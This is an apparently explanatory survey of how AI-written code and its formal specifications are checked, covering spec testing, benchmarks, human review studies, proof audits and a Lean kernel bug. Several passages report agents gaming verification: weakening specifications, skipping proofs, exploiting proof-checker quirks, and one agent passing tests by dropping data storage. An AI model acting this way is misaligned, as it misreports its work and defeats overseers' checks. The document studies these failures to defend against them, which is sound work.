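The moment $s_{i+1}$ again lies in both booking i and booking i + 1. This version is slightly easier to prove because it also covers bookings of zero length. For example, a reminder that starts and ends at 10 now contains the moment 10, so it clashes with a meeting from 9 to 12. An agent that picked whichever reading was easier to prove would pick this one. In an office with back-to-back meetings, its fully proven program would report a clash every time one meeting ended as the next began, though a dentist who cleans the room between patients might want that behaviour.

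Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, define the user's intent as the set U of all programs the user would accept. No tool can test whether a program belongs to U, because only the user knows what U contains. The users they have in mind can't test it either, because they can't read programs. A specification also defines a set of programs, and a verifier can test whether a program belongs to that set. Even a good specification usually also allows programs outside U, because people leave out details. The request "create a file at /some/path", for example, leaves open the file's contents, its owner and who may read it.

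The available tests therefore compare a specification with a substitute for the user's intent, such as example answers or a second specification. Any mistake in the substitute limits what the test can find.

### Running the specification on right and wrong answers

A tester can treat the postcondition as a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. For the bookings [9,12) and [10,11), it should accept the answer "clash" and reject "no clash". Testing with wrong answers is essential because, under the definitions in *Spec-Harness* (2026), a postcondition that is always true gets a perfect score on correct outputs. *Spec-Harness* therefore also alters each correct output in up to five ways and measures how many of the altered outputs the postcondition rejects.

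*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) shows why such tests are worth running even when the proof succeeds. In different attempts at the same problem, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. Dafny verified the program every time, so only the tests exposed the two mistakes. With this kind of feedback, the final specifications for 106 of 110 programs were logically equivalent to an expert's.

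A computer can't run every postcondition. Checking "some moment lies in both bookings", for example, would mean trying infinitely many moments. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each problem two postconditions in Lean. One states the requirement as clearly as possible, and the other states it in a form that Lean can evaluate, such as "the later start comes before the earlier end". Once the two are proved to agree on all valid inputs, Lean can run any number of test cases against the second.

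Wang and colleagues produced 3,037 problems in this format. When they tried to prove that each problem's two postconditions agreed, they found errors in 31 problems that had passed all the tests and several model judges. Most of these errors were in the clearer version, which the tests never run. But two postconditions can agree and both be wrong. The researchers reviewed 300 problems by hand and found errors in 21. Nine of these errors were misreadings shared by both postconditions.

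Tests on chosen answers also miss any case left out of the selection. A test suite settles the meaning of "clash" only if it includes two bookings where one ends exactly when the other begins, and its author understood the word as the user did.

### Verus-SpecGym

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026) uses tests of this kind to measure how well agents write specifications. The benchmark has 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. The agent reads each problem in words and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. It can run Verus and try three sample cases, and it has up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

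One of the paper's illustrations is a search for the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, with the answer −1 if k is missing. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification for this task can go wrong in four ways:

| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition rejects valid inputs | Every entry must be larger than the one before | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
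| The precondition accepts invalid inputs | The list may be unsorted | Nobody can prove a correct binary search |
| The postcondition rejects correct outputs | The answer may never be −1 | No program can satisfy it when k is missing |
| The postcondition accepts wrong outputs | Any position of k will do | A program that answers 3 for the list above passes |

The first and last mistakes are dangerous because they can lead a verifier to approve a program that gives the user wrong answers. The other two mostly waste effort on proofs that can't succeed.

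Many of the hidden tests come from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces competitors write to try to break other people's programs after those programs pass the official tests. If the site rejects a hack as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the hack is valid and the program answers wrongly, that answer becomes a realistic wrong output that the postcondition should reject. Each problem has 234 tests on average, and a specification must pass all of them. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model wrote a specification that passed every test, and the percentage it would have scored without the invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

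| Model | All tests | Only valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5 | 24.8 |

The last three are open models, and many of their failures were syntax errors, which are weak evidence of whether they understood the problem. Training can help a lot with this. Wang and colleagues trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on their own Lean problems, partly with test results as the reward. The share of held-out problems it solved within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, higher than any frontier model they compared it with.

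Models could often write a program to solve a problem that they couldn't specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Codex on 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, and it solved 153 of them in Python. It was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, approving 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test.

A competition problem gives the range of every number and usually includes worked examples. A request like "report a clash between bookings" does neither, so the same models would probably do worse on ordinary users' requests.

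### Witnesses and planted bugs

Some checks need no example answers. One is to require a witness, meaning an input that satisfies the precondition together with an output that satisfies the postcondition. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the contract.

Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. A model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. Requiring a witness, meaning a value of x that satisfies the condition, would have exposed the problem. But a single witness doesn't establish much. A clash contract whose precondition allowed only lists with one booking would have plenty of witnesses, even though a lone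 booking has nothing to clash with.

A tester can also plant a bug in the program and run the verifier again. If the broken program still passes, the specification is too weak to exclude the bug. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) automates this for Dafny. In one example, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least zero. The tool replaced the whole function with "return 0", and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. Anyone can confirm that the specification is weak by rerunning Dafny, without relying on a model's judgment.

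The absence of such a bug is weaker evidence, since a broken program may fail to verify only because the old loop invariant no longer fits it, even though the contract would allow its outputs. DafnyCert therefore first tries to prove that the contract allows only one output for each input. It calls the function twice on the same input and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the function's contract to reason about the calls, so the proof can succeed only if the contract determines the output. Silva and colleagues obtained a proof of strength or a planted bug for all 3,910 functions in their collection, 91.3% of them automatically.

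A "strong" specification in this sense can still be wrong. Both clash contracts are strong because each gives exactly one answer for every list, but they differ on whether touching bookings clash. The contract for `sort` counts as weak because it allows bookings with the same start time in either order, as intended.

### Comparing with a second version

A second specification can reveal a misreading of the request that planted bugs can't. An orchestrator could have two agents write the contract separately, from the request alone, and ask a solver for an input on which the contracts differ. If only one contract counts a meeting's end time as part of the meeting, the solver will return something like a meeting from 9 to 12 and another from 12 to 13. Comparing the wording of the contracts wouldn't work, because one requirement can have many correct formal versions, as *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026)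 points out.

The second agent shouldn't see the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies models that write specifications from a request and a program that may be wrong, and it uses the label "misled" in addition to "wrong" and "weak". Even without the code, two agents may misread the request in the same way, and then neither comparison nor voting catches the error.

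The second version can also be a program. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having an agent prove that the fast one is equivalent to it. For the bookings, the slow program would compare every pair, but someone still has to choose between "<" and "≤".

A third option is to translate the contract back into English. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards finding sorting in the contract and tends to approve it. Their tool therefore has one model describe the contract without seeing the request, and another compare that description with the request. In one test, the request was to remove the first element of an array. The first model described the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the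 second flagged the mismatch.

Amster and colleagues tested this on 362 Dafny contracts, all of which Dafny could verify, though about half were faulty. Averaged over good and faulty contracts, claimcheck's verdict was right 93.1% of the time. A single model that saw both the request and the contract scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when given claimcheck's list of differences to look for or ignore. Most of the improvement over 88.9% came from fewer false alarms. When the researchers tried different models as the judge and let the judge see the contract as well, the strongest model gained almost nothing from the extra step.

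None of this resolves an ambiguous request. A description saying that touching bookings count as a clash is consistent with "report a clash between bookings", so a model has no grounds to reject it, although the user might object.

### Asking the user

A well-chosen example lets the user pick the intended meaning without reading any logic. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) discusses a request to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean turning [1, 2, 2, 3] into either [1, 2, 3] or [1, 3]. A model can write a postcondition for each reading, and the user can choose between them. For the bookings, the solver's counterexample can be put to the user as a question: "One meeting ends at 12 and another starts at 12. Is that a clash?"

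This works only for differences that some agent has noticed. If neither version of the contract mentions rooms, comparing them won't raise the question of what happens when the office opens a second room.

Councilman and colleagues instead propose that the user confirm a complete formal statement, written in a query language that is precise but close to ordinary English. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing many computers at once. It then checks whether the Ansible program that a model has written satisfies the confirmed query.

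The query can be much simpler than the program because it describes only the result. Suppose an administrator wants the Python library numpy on every machine. The program has to use the right installer and package name for each version of Linux, and many generated programs in the study got this wrong. A user who doesn't know the difference between `numpy` and `python3-numpy` can still confirm that numpy is the library they wanted.

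On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. These figures measure the verifier's performance, not how often a user would notice that the query itself was wrong. The method needs a separate query language for each field. Ansible is a good place to start because most of its programs install software, edit files and start services, so a small vocabulary can cover much of what they do.

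### How well people read specifications

The best evidence suggests that people often fail to notice when a specification is wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, short functions with postconditions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They were equally confident either way, and more experienced programmers did no better.

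The largest difference was for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it should return [1], but the incorrect postcondition required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw the incorrect postcondition noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

Explanations in English made no overall difference. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. An orchestrator that shows users a model's summary of a contract could mislead them in the same way if the summary is incomplete.

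Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these participants decided that a postcondition was wrong, they had worked through an example that violated it, mostly to confirm a suspicion. This fits the idea of showing users revealing examples, although the study didn't test that idea.

The results may not carry over fully to verified code. In this study, a postcondition was "incorrect" if it rejected some right answers, but the greater danger in a verified program is a postcondition that accepts wrong ones. The closest measure of that danger was a rating of how completely each postcondition described the function, and for correct postconditions the ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the postcondition could catch. The participants also judged functions that somebody else had described, and users might do better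 with their own requests, since they know what they meant.

*SpecSyn* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with 17 graduate students rating the tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones for helping them understand the code and for capturing what it should do. But these ratings measure how good the specifications seemed, and participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study were confident about specifications they had misjudged. Careful readers also miss weak specifications. DafnyCert's results differed from 20 of the 218 labels that people had assigned by hand in one Dafny collection, and in 19 of those cases people had labelled a weak specification as strong.

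### Reviewing specifications instead of code

Some engineers nevertheless argue that people should review specifications and stop reading code. De Moura notes that agents write code faster than anyone can read it, and that many developers already accept changes unread. If a proof covers every input, he argues, people can concentrate on deciding what the program should do. "Specification becomes the core engineering discipline," he writes, and he thinks a specification is easier to write than a fast implementation. He also expects proof attempts to improve specifications. Tests pass when they share a wrong assumption with the code, but a proof attempt exposes that assumption. A public specification also lets people dispute what "correct" should mean for a voting system or a medical device.

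His main example is the compression library zlib, which an agent rewrote in Lean. The central theorem says that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte. Most readers can understand that statement, though few could review the code. But the theorem doesn't describe everything a user wants from the library, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The format's written standard and zlib's existing test suite are needed to rule them out.

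Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, gives an example of what can go wrong when a requirement is missing. A coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The modified database passed all the tests, and it would also have passed any proof that didn't mention storage.

At least one company has stopped reviewing code even though it has no proofs that the code is correct. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, the security firm StrongDM announced in February 2026 that agents write and test its production software. People write the specifications, design the test scenarios, and monitor the scores.

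Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, offers the most detailed plan for doing this with formal proof. Agents write the code and the proofs, and people read only the specifications. Since an agent might weaken a specification to make its proof easier, Hickey locks the specification while the agent works on the code. Every proposed change also goes through four automatic gates before a person opens it:

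1. The system hides the code, loop invariants and helper lemmas, so that the reviewer sees only changes to public contracts and shared definitions.
2. A program checks that the proof has no gaps or added axioms and that the specification is well formed.
3. The system demands a witness, then plants bugs in the code and confirms that the proof fails for each one.
4. A separate agent works out example inputs and outputs from the original request and proves that the specification implies them. The system also reports speed, memory use and program size.

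In Hickey's illustration, the reviewer reads 15 lines of specification instead of 350 lines of code and 1,200 lines of proof. Hickey estimates that the approach would reduce human review by more than 90%, but he hasn't measured this.

Suppose the user thinks touching bookings don't clash, but an agent writes "≤" in the contract, which means they do. The second and third gates will let this through, because the proof is complete, a witness exists and planted bugs break the proof. The fourth will catch it only if the separate agent tries touching bookings and reads "clash" as the user does. Otherwise the reviewer has to notice one wrong character in a formula that looks reasonable. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study missed this kind of mistake half the time.

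Hickey calls his paper a proposal. The checks for proof gaps, witnesses and planted bugs are already in daily use in a public Lean project, but much of the larger system doesn't exist yet. He had not yet run his experiment on whether people can read the specifications. He plans to give software engineers and language models five specifications, each in two formal languages and in ordinary mathematical notation, and ask them questions about each. To catch readers who answer from memory, one question per specification has no answer in the text, and a control version contains a deliberately wrong clause.

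Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, agree that specification is now the bottleneck, but object that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and a language model may have written both. They describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of part of Etcd, a distributed database. That part implements Raft, a published algorithm for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially returned the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code, so anyone who reviewed it instead of the code would be reviewing a different program. Specifications from the leading models in the benchmark scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

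This part of the objection applies less to Dafny or Verus, which check the code itself. For tools that check a separate model, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into the model mechanically. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

Whichever verifier is used, someone has to decide what "correct" means before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several processes is correct. It might mean that items leave in the order they arrived, that no process can block the others, or that the queue never corrupts memory. Someone also has to decide which operations count as indivisible. If these choices don't match what the user needs, even a valid proof won't help them.

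Many products also have no short specification. An application for booking meeting rooms has to send reminders, handle cancellations and cope with a lost connection. A specification of all that could be nearly as long as the code, so reading it would save little time, and no postcondition can express whether the calendar is pleasant to use. De Moura's targets include cryptography, compression, parsers and compilers, which often have a written standard or a one-line property. Hickey likewise recommends full specifications for small, high-risk components such as parsers and access controls. For large existing programs with entangled parts, he suggests keeping the current language and verifying what its own tools can handle.

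Reviewing specifications therefore makes the most sense for parts like `scan`, which have short contracts and behaviour that a few examples can illustrate. For those parts, an orchestrator could show the reviewer the formula and the inputs on which plausible readings differ. A user who would miss the difference between "<" and "≤" can still see that a meeting ending at 12 shouldn't clash with one starting at 12.

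## What audits of accepted proofs have found

An orchestrator normally merges a part and moves on once a verifier has accepted it. Several research groups have re-examined accepted work to find out what the proofs established. They found a few faults in the proof checkers and many more in the contracts.

### Three levels of "verified"

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty et al.) splits the claim that a program is verified into three questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user required.

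Two small Dafny programs, both meant to return the largest number in a list, show how the answers can differ. In the first, the specification file correctly defines the maximum in a condition called `MaxCorrect`, but the code has no postcondition, so Dafny accepts the program without checking its result against `MaxCorrect`. In the second, the postcondition requires the result to satisfy `MaxCorrect`, but `MaxCorrect` is true of every number that isn't negative. Dafny therefore accepts the program even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

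A simple check called the ensures-binding gate catches the missing postcondition. It reads the code without running it and requires at least one postcondition that mentions a condition or function from the specification file. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second per part. It can't detect a definition that is too weak; that requires testing with wrong answers, as the previous section described.

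Vempaty and colleagues added the gate to their own pipeline after about 27% of the parts that Dafny accepted failed it. They then rebuilt a pipeline that other researchers published in 2025, which writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows their results on three sets of short programming tasks. The last two columns are percentages of the accepted programs.

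| Benchmark | Dafny accepts (%) | Has any postcondition (%) | Postcondition refers to the specification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2 | 10.9 | 2.3 |

The likely cause is that the model imitated the example in the pipeline's prompt. The example shows a function without a postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements such as "expect the answer for this input to be 7". Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and tests them only when the program runs. It still proved other properties of the programs, such as that they always finish. Most of the programs were also right, but the evidence for this comes from the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval samples passed, and not from the proofs.

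The gate rejects a postcondition that names nothing from the specification file, even a meaningful one such as requiring the result to be twice x. It also accepts a named condition that is always true. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. The finding that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition is firmer, because for those programs Dafny proved nothing about whether the answers are right.

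### Verified programs that fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues' own seven-agent pipeline delivers only parts that have passed the gate. On two Rust benchmarks, they ran hidden tests on the programs whose parts were all verified. On MBPP-Rust, a set of basic programming tasks, 124 of 1,080 such programs failed (11.48%). On the LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

A weak specification is one possible reason. Vempaty and colleagues list others, including errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, mistakes in the tests, and programs that run out of time or memory. The last could matter a lot, because when Breen and colleagues tested their verified competition programs, every failure was of that kind.

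A correct program can satisfy a contract that also allows incorrect programs, so passing the tests doesn't show that the contract is right. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed the benchmark's checks that the contract matched the experts' version. Those 535 were about 35% of all fully verified programs, including the ones that failed the tests.

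*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with other systems. It examined 13,716 Verus files that five models wrote for 762 tasks, using four workflows. Three checks were applied to the contracts: that the precondition could be met and the postcondition was not always true, that the contract gave the right verdict on sample answers, and that Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three.

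In one example, the task is to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract requires the result to have the minimum length but does not require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], [9] would satisfy the contract.

The sample answers exposed faults in 23.6% of the accepted files. Verus proved 63.2% of the remaining files equivalent to the reference. The others aren't necessarily wrong, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two contracts differ. The workflows and models with the highest acceptance rates did not consistently write the best contracts, so a developer who chooses a system by its acceptance rate may get the one with the loosest contracts.

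### When the reference is wrong

Several of these checks compare a contract with an expert-written reference, which can also be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. For each problem, an agent must write a specification from a natural-language description without seeing the reference specification. It must then prove that the two specifications are equivalent, write a program, and prove that the program satisfies the reference.

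The researchers ran all these steps with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent could report that a fault made a task impossible, but had to support this with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers inspected the work of the Claude agent, the strongest of the three, and sent their findings to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all.

Auditors found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. In 48 of these, the main problem was how the author had expressed the idea in Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For the bookings program, "if two bookings clash, the answer is 'clash'" would become "two bookings clash and the answer is 'clash'". No program can satisfy the second version, because it is false for every list without a clash. In another 21 specifications, the author had misread the description in words. Faults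 elsewhere in the benchmark made four problems impossible, two of them because they depended on unsolved questions in mathematics.

Trying to prove programs correct, which De Moura expects to reveal wrong assumptions, exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For 34 of the others, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. Comparing two independently written specifications revealed more of the errors.

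### Why equivalence is not enough

Even with a sound reference, requiring equivalence can reject good specifications. For 13 problems, the description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and no agent's specification matched the reading used in the reference. The readings differed most often on inputs at the edge of what the description covers. Asking for alternative readings barely helped. For 105 problems where Claude had no match from an earlier round, it wrote 290 specifications with different readings, but only 15, for 11 problems, proved equivalent to the reference.

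Requiring equivalence can also let bad specifications through. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the form

$$\forall f.\;\; \big(\forall x.\; P(f,x)\big) \;\leftrightarrow\; \big(\forall x.\; Q(f,x)\big)$$

which means that a program f satisfies specification P on every input x exactly when it satisfies specification Q on every input. Suppose P is right for every list of bookings except the empty one, for which it accepts no answer at all. Suppose Q accepts no answer for a list with one booking, and for every other list it accepts only the wrong answer. No program satisfies either specification, so both sides of the theorem are false for every f, and the theorem is true. Claude proved two such empty equivalences during the audit.

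Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each of them. Either check would catch this example. On the empty list, P accepts nothing and Q accepts "clash", so comparing them on that input shows that they differ.

Under CLEVER's own rules, the best agent completed 59 of the 161 problems from description to proven program, compared with one problem in the benchmark's original evaluation. When the researchers instead accepted any specification that was a valid reading of the description, and left out the four impossible problems, Claude completed 96.2% of the rest. The agents made the validity judgments behind that figure, although the researchers checked Claude's.

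Theorem-proving benchmarks have related faults. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample to the theorem. The totals aren't error rates, because many versions contain the same problems and most findings are only warnings.

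Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it defines division by zero as 0. A contract for a theatre could define free seats as capacity minus tickets sold. With 100 seats and 103 tickets sold, this would give 0 free seats, and a proof based on that number could miss the overbooking.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. In response, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote a Xena Project blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions to ask before relying on such code, particularly if an AI wrote it. The questions work equally well for a program, with its contract in place of the theorem.

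| Question | What can go wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A missing condition, a misleading definition, or a different theorem | Someone who reads the statement and every definition it uses |
| Does the code compile? | Missing files or an incompatible version of Lean | A fresh build in a sandbox, with the Lean version fixed |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Placeholders, added axioms, or a changed statement | Lean's list of axioms, and the comparator tool |
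| Does it exploit a fault in the kernel? | The kernel accepts a false theorem | Several independent kernels, all up to date |

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but isn't. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will pass. A mistake that only weakens a true statement leaves it true, so a proof of it can still pass.

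Lean code can also prove less than its readers assume. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

Reading the statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every group of a certain kind. To understand what the proof establishes, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable for this theorem, because a wrong definition of one group would probably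 leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. It is a poor argument for a program's contract, where a mistake can just as easily simplify the proof.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He worked in a sandbox because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs, including ones that delete files.

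An editor can show that Lean has checked a theorem even though the proof relies on an unfinished lemma elsewhere. According to The Lean Language Reference, the command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three standard axioms are harmless. If `sorryAx` appears, a placeholder remains somewhere, and any other axiom is an assumption that someone has added.

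An added axiom can be legitimate, for example when it stands for a known result that would take too long to prove in Lean. But Rute (2025) wrote in the Lean community's chat that each one makes the proof twice as hard to trust. Some proofs also run compiled code to finish a long calculation. This adds the compiler to the trusted base, and it also shows up in the list of axioms.

The list can't show that an agent has changed the theorem's statement, but Comparator, the tool from the first section, can detect this. Comparator can also run a second kernel, but this option is off in the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, so an orchestrator has to turn it on.

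Systems built on other verifiers need equivalent checks, such as AxDafny's checks for changed specifications and skipped proofs. Ma and colleagues run a similar audit on every submission during training. An agent may add assertions inside a function, because the verifier still has to prove them, but not a precondition, which would make the problem easier.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a self-audit of a small website written by AI agents, which applied Buzzard's questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files. Two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems depended on an extra standard axiom, although nobody had edited them, because Lean's library had changed. The most serious problems were thirteen English statements on the site that overstated what the files proved. Only comparing the English with the formal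 statements revealed them.

### The kernel accepts a false theorem

Buzzard's last question became pressing on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The "disproof" contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different language, accepted it.

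The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any theorem follows, and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the fault because an earlier stage rejects such definitions, but the disproof used code that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

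Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had left out, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated fault, which its developers had since fixed. The disproof worked only because it exploited both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its developer had copied that part of the design.

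Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that checking proofs with a second, independent checker is worthwhile. He knows of no case where one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He also argues that kernels like Lean's, which check complete stored proofs, have to contain too much code. The older design he prefers keeps a small set of inference rules in the kernel and doesn't need to store proofs. He acknowledges that proof assistants of that type have had soundness bugs too.

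The postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, contains some evidence against his view. A researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This only partially answers Paulson, because the faults were found by a deliberate search and not by nanoda checking a proof that someone had relied on. But it suggests that an up-to-date second kernel would have stopped most attempts to exploit them.

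AI also helped people find other faults that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug didn't affect proofs checked with comparator. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's usual marks of approval beside it. The cause was a fault in how Lean handles text, and the kernel's logic was sound. The next section describes a similar case, an overflow found beneath a verified compression library.

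Lean's developers responded by making it easier to use several kernels. Since October 2026, Lean has included four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler errors, the developers also produced a Rust version, con-ron, which uses a different compiler. Rechecking with outside kernels doesn't yet work well for the largest projects, at least one of which now exceeds 50 million lines.

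### How common the faults are

These audits show that the faults exist, but not how often they occur in careful projects. CLEVER's references were exercises that nobody depended on, and a company that runs its business on a contract has more reason to notice mistakes in it. The low rates in *Verified but Vacuous* come from one model, given a prompt with no request for postconditions. Wang and colleagues identified 36 likely defects among 61 reference contracts, but they had picked those 61 out of 762 because the contracts looked suspicious. If all 36 are real, at least 4.7% of the 762 are faulty.

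Deliberate tricks may be rarer than honest mistakes. In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems had seldom exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look convincing, though he expected that this could become more common. The rate depends on what the agent gains from such tricks. In Ma and colleagues' training runs, attempts to change the specification or skip the proof fell to 0.4% of submissions on one task once they were penalized. Buzzard has no reason to think that the Lean code for OpenAI's papers would fail his checks, but nobody has yet done those checks for many of the papers.

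Audits can also miss faults. In one CLEVER problem, the reference specification and the agent's specification used the same faulty helper function, so the two were proved equivalent and no agent reported a problem. The researchers found the fault only when they read the results themselves.

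## Large programs built or proved by agents

Most of the programs in the benchmarks and audits so far would fit on a few printed pages. In 2026, agents also built or proved programs of 100,000 lines or more. The earliest of these projects had no proofs and relied on tests to guide the agents.

### A C compiler with GCC as the reference

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build Linux for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, though on x86 it needs some help from an existing compiler. It can also compile other large programs, such as the PostgreSQL database.

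The agents chose their own tasks, with no planner to split the work. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session, with no memory of the previous one, whenever it finished a task. The agent looked for the most obvious remaining problem and claimed it by adding a small file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version-control program Git forced one of them to choose another. The agents could communicate only through notes in the project's files. They often ran into merge conflicts, which they resolved themselves.

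In the experiments on shared codebases, parallel agents without a coordinator did badly. Here, a large test suite replaced the coordinator. When many independent tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one and work until it passed. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, and other agents' samples covered the remaining files.

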